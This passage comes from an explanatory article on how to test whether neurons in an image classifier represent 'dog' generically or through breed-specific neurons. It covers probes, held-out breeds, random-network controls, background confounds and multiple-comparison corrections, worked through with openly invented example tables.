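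The check can't distinguish superposition from composition, because composition also activates several neurons at once. For example, a model might represent living female footballers with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. The wider table helps tell the two apart, because an ear neuron should respond to the same kind of ear on other animals, while a superposed neuron should respond to things with no visible connection.

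Precision and recall show whether a neuron's concept is broader or narrower than the label. Neuron 2 has 100% precision and 15% recall as a test for "dog", so it represents something narrower than "dog". Among the dogs, neuron 1 has 25% precision and 90% recall as a test for "beagle", so it represents something broader than "beagle". However, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a neuron in superposition can also have high recall and low precision.

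A probe that uses only a few neurons can miss duplicates. If the layer had two identical copies of neuron 1, the probe would need only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen neurons and searching again until no useful neurons remain.

They also suggest that results from a small model may not hold in a larger one. A small language model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. A probe that reads a single neuron would then do worse in the larger model. A generic dog neuron might likewise split into separate neurons for different breeds.

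In the invented example, the "beagle" curve rises from 80% to 88%. The whole rise depends on neuron 6, because a lawn makes a beagle more likely than a pug or a poodle when no breed neuron is on. If every photograph had a plain background, the curve would be flat at 80%, so the rise does not show that several neurons share the breed.

### A dog probe for unseen breeds

A "dog" probe may only be adding up the activations of breed neurons. A stricter test is to train the probe on 59 breeds and some of the other animals, then test it on the remaining 59 breeds and different photographs of other animals.

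Suppose the invented probe learns "dog" from beagles and huskies. The most accurate probe outputs "dog" if neuron 1, 2 or 3 is on. Neurons 4 and 5 are never on during training, so they receive no weight. The probe scores 93% on new photographs of the training breeds and 90% on pugs and poodles, because neuron 1 responds to them too. If neuron 1 didn't exist, accuracy would fall from 80% to 50%, and the probe would classify every pug and poodle as another animal.

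A weak generic neuron can escape this test. Suppose it has an activation of a for every dog, each breed neuron has an activation of 1 for its own breed, and all are zero for other animals. Most probes penalise large weights, so consider the smallest weights that give a score of 1 to each of n training breeds. If the generic neuron has weight g, each trained breed neuron needs a weight of 1 − ag. Minimising g² + n(1 − ag)² gives an unseen breed a score of

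ag = na² / (1 + na²)

With 59 training breeds and a = 1, an unseen breed scores 0.98, close to the score of a familiar breed. With a = 0.1 it scores only 0.37, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject every unseen dog, even though other animals score zero. The probe's ranking of the photographs is therefore worth reporting alongside its accuracy at a fixed threshold.

A broadly tuned family should transfer to some breeds better than others. In the earlier table for such a family, a probe whose weights are the average activations of beagles and huskies minus those of the cat gives the beagle a score of 0.91, the husky 0.81 and the cat 0.23. Of the breeds not used to train the probe, the golden retriever scores 1.04 and the pug 0.54, just below the midpoint of 0.545 between the training dogs' average score and the cat's.

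A random split of the breeds would often put Norfolk terriers in one half and Norwich terriers in the other, so a neuron for terriers could help the probe recognise dogs from breeds it wasn't trained on. A second run should hold out whole groups of related breeds, such as all the terriers.

The design has precedents outside dog breeds. *End-to-End Efficient Representation Learning via Cascading Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) takes 119 broader categories that each contain exactly two ImageNet classes, then trains on one class from each pair and tests on the other. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), linear probes on CLIP learned to judge whether two shapes were the same, and were generally highly accurate on the kind of picture they were trained on. The probes for CLIP's ResNet-50 failed on every other kind. Probes didn't transfer even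 between two tasks that both depended on shape, which suggests that they had learned a signal other than shape.

Malashin and colleagues trained probes on the 1000 fine labels and scored them on broad categories as well. This shows when a network can place an image in the right group, but a family of neurons strictly tuned to breeds would also pass, because any breed counts as a dog.

Transfer to unseen breeds may be weak even if a shared direction exists. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) tested how far networks extended a category from a few examples. Networks trained only on specific labels had an extremely weak tendency to extend it to an everyday category such as "dog". Adding almost any broader label during training strengthened this tendency.

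### What the next layer adds up

If a breed family represents "dog" jointly, some neuron in the next layer may add its members' outputs together. One can check for this directly in the weights. The two invented neurons below take input from the six above.

| Next-layer neuron | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 | From 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
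| B | 0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Neuron A pools the family into a dog detector, and neuron B uses the same family to separate beagles from other breeds. A simple score for pooling over a family of m neurons is

pooling = (sum of the weights) / (√m × length of the list of weights)

The score is 1 if all the weights are equal and positive. For neurons 2 to 5, A scores 0.996 and B scores 0. Random weights for m neurons would typically score about 1/√m from zero, which is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.09 for 118. A score of 0.5 could therefore easily arise by chance in the invented family of four, but would be very unlikely to in a full set of 118 breeds.

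In a real network, one should first multiply each weight by the typical activation of its input neuron, since a small weight on a very active neuron can matter more than a large weight on a less active one. Convolutional weights also vary with position, as in InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, and summing them into a single total for each pair of neurons would hide their spatial arrangement.

The weights from a neuron in the last hidden layer show directly how it affects the score of each label. A generic dog neuron should raise the scores of all 118 breeds by similar amounts, while a beagle neuron should raise only the beagle score. Gurnee and colleagues used the same method on language model neurons that respond to punctuation at the end of a sentence, and found that they made most capitalized words more probable as the next word and most lower-case words less probable.

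Neuron A could get its evidence for dogs from neuron 1, from the breed family or from both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a tiny network with the same ambiguity. Two internal neurons each copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. Removing either neuron leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so either one alone, or both together, could explain it. Turning on either neuron while the input is off also turns on the output, which shows that both can drive it. The equivalent test here is to turn on neuron 1 while the classifier processes a photograph of a cat and see whether A responds, then do the same with neuron 2.

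### Untrained networks

One should also run every step on a network of the same design with random weights. This control overturned a claim by Nasr and colleagues, who had reported that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in one layer of an ImageNet classifier were selective for the number of dots in a picture. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) found that 12.8% were selective in the same network before any training.

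They also blamed the original test's small sample, which had seven pictures for each combination of number and drawing style. With 20 pictures per combination, the trained network's share fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero.

Chance alone does not fully explain why 12.8% of the untrained units counted as selective, however. A unit counted as selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) and neither style nor the combination of the two did. If the test's assumptions hold, about 1% of units with purely random responses should pass. The untrained units must have responded to something that varied with number, or their responses violated those assumptions. The test also becomes harder to pass as pictures are added, because even a tiny effect of style eventually becomes significant. For breeds, reporting the size of an effect, such as the breed share, is therefore safer than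 counting significant neurons.

Zhang and Wu also trained a network to count, and 68.4% of its units passed. About 60% still passed with 100 pictures per combination, so the test could detect real selectivity. The classifier with merged breed labels suggested earlier would check whether this protocol can too.

Probes also need to be compared with probes on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that use the activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review is positive. They beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the words and remained after passing through random layers. Colour and texture could likewise allow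 a dog probe to succeed on an untrained classifier.

The comparison with B random networks gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 networks, the lowest possible value is 0.0099.

Whether a test finds selective units can depend on the threshold for calling a unit selective. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found face-selective units in untrained networks. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports such units only in trained networks, but it used a very strict threshold, which may partly explain the difference. Researchers should therefore set the threshold before testing either trained or untrained networks.

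### Shuffled labels and rotated axes

Shuffling the breed labels among the dog photographs shows how large a breed share can arise by chance. For the dog probe, a better control is to replace the 118 breeds with 118 random classes and repeat the test on unseen members. A probe trained on half of a random group should fail on the other half. If it succeeds, something other than a shared category is responsible. Malashin and colleagues used random groups of classes in much the same way to rule out a rival explanation.

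Rotating the axes tests whether single neurons matter. Mixing neurons 1 and 6 at 45 degrees gives two new axes, each of which separates dogs from other animals with only 70% accuracy, compared with 90% for neuron 1. A probe using both new axes still reaches 90%. If rotation left the accuracy of small probes unchanged in a real layer, "dog" would have no special connection to single neurons. This control changed the conclusion in the earlier dispute over whether random directions are as meaningful as neurons.

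However, rotation doesn't affect probes that use every neuron and are trained with the usual penalty on squared weights. With these probes, the test on unseen breeds can therefore reveal a generic direction, but it can't show whether that direction is a single neuron.

### Backgrounds, crops and coat colour

Neuron 6 shows how a response to the background can be mistaken for a response to a breed. Cropping the photographs to the dog would remove most of the lawns, and the neuron's breed share would fall from 0.36 towards zero. Agrawal and colleagues measured selectivity inside boxes around the objects for this reason. Crops still include some grass between the legs, and they make the dog larger in the picture, so a cut-out dog on a plain background is a useful second test.

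Backgrounds can also produce what looks like a generic dog direction. A neuron for leads that fired on 60% of the photographs of every breed, and never on other animals, would give a probe 80% accuracy on unseen breeds. Erasing the dog and keeping the background, the opposite of cropping, would reveal the problem. Bersch and colleagues have already shown with an erasure test that the background alone is sometimes enough to identify the class.

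Looking only at the part of an image that makes a neuron respond can change the neuron's label, as it did for InceptionV1's apparent clock detector.

Coat colour is harder to remove because it is part of the dog. If every breed came in a single colour, a neuron for pale coats could have a breed share of 1. Breeds with several colours help show whether a neuron responds to breed or colour. A Labrador neuron should respond to black, yellow and chocolate Labradors, while a neuron for pale coats should respond to yellow Labradors and white poodles. Greyscale copies remove differences in hue but not in brightness. AlexNet's white-dog neuron, which later became a waterfall neuron, shows why it is important to test for colour.

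### Searching many neurons

If a layer has 512 neurons and the dataset has 118 breeds, there are 60,416 neuron-breed pairs to test. Testing each pair at p < 0.01 would produce about 600 false positives in a layer with no breed neurons.

The paper on interpretability takes the dead salmon in its title from a demonstration of this mistake. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods common at the time. The analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of places in the brain.

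The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00000017. Estimating p-values that small by shuffling labels would take about six million shuffles. A method that needs less computation is to record only the highest score among all 60,416 pairs in each shuffle. A neuron's score with the unshuffled labels then has to exceed nearly all of those highest scores, and 100 shuffles are enough for a threshold of 0.01.

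### What each code predicts

The invented layer contains two codes, a generic neuron and a strict breed family, so the predictions below apply to groups of neurons and not necessarily to a whole layer. Several results fit more than one code, so the last column gives a check that distinguishes the two most likely codes. If the results suggest a broadly tuned family, one can then use the separability and mixture indices to test whether it forms a single multidimensional feature.

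| Code | Neurons on the plot | "Dog" probe as k grows | Dog probe on unseen breeds | Next layer's weights | Also fits, and how to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generic neuron | High dog separation, low breed share | High at k = 1, then nearly flat | Works for all breeds | One large weight into dog detectors; similar weights to every breed label | A neuron for leads or lawns: erase the dog |
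| Strict breed family | Dog separation near 0.5, high breed share | Rises slowly, with one neuron on at a time | Fails | Equal weights where the network pools "dog"; opposite signs where it separates breeds | Narrow pieces of one continuous breed feature: try crossbreeds |
| Broadly tuned family | Fairly high on both | Rises quickly, then levels off | Works best for breeds like the training ones | Similar weights from neurons for similar breeds | Attributes: test the same ears or coat on other animals |
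| Composition of attributes | Scattered, some with dog separation below 0.5 | Rises, with several neurons on together | Works if the breeds share attributes that other animals lack | Parts combine, and also feed detectors for other animals | Superposition: look for responses to unrelated things |
| Superposition with unrelated things | Almost anywhere | Rises, with several neurons on together | Works only if the breeds share a direction | Mixed weights that make sense only in combination | A broadly tuned family, if the test shows only dogs: add cars and other objects |
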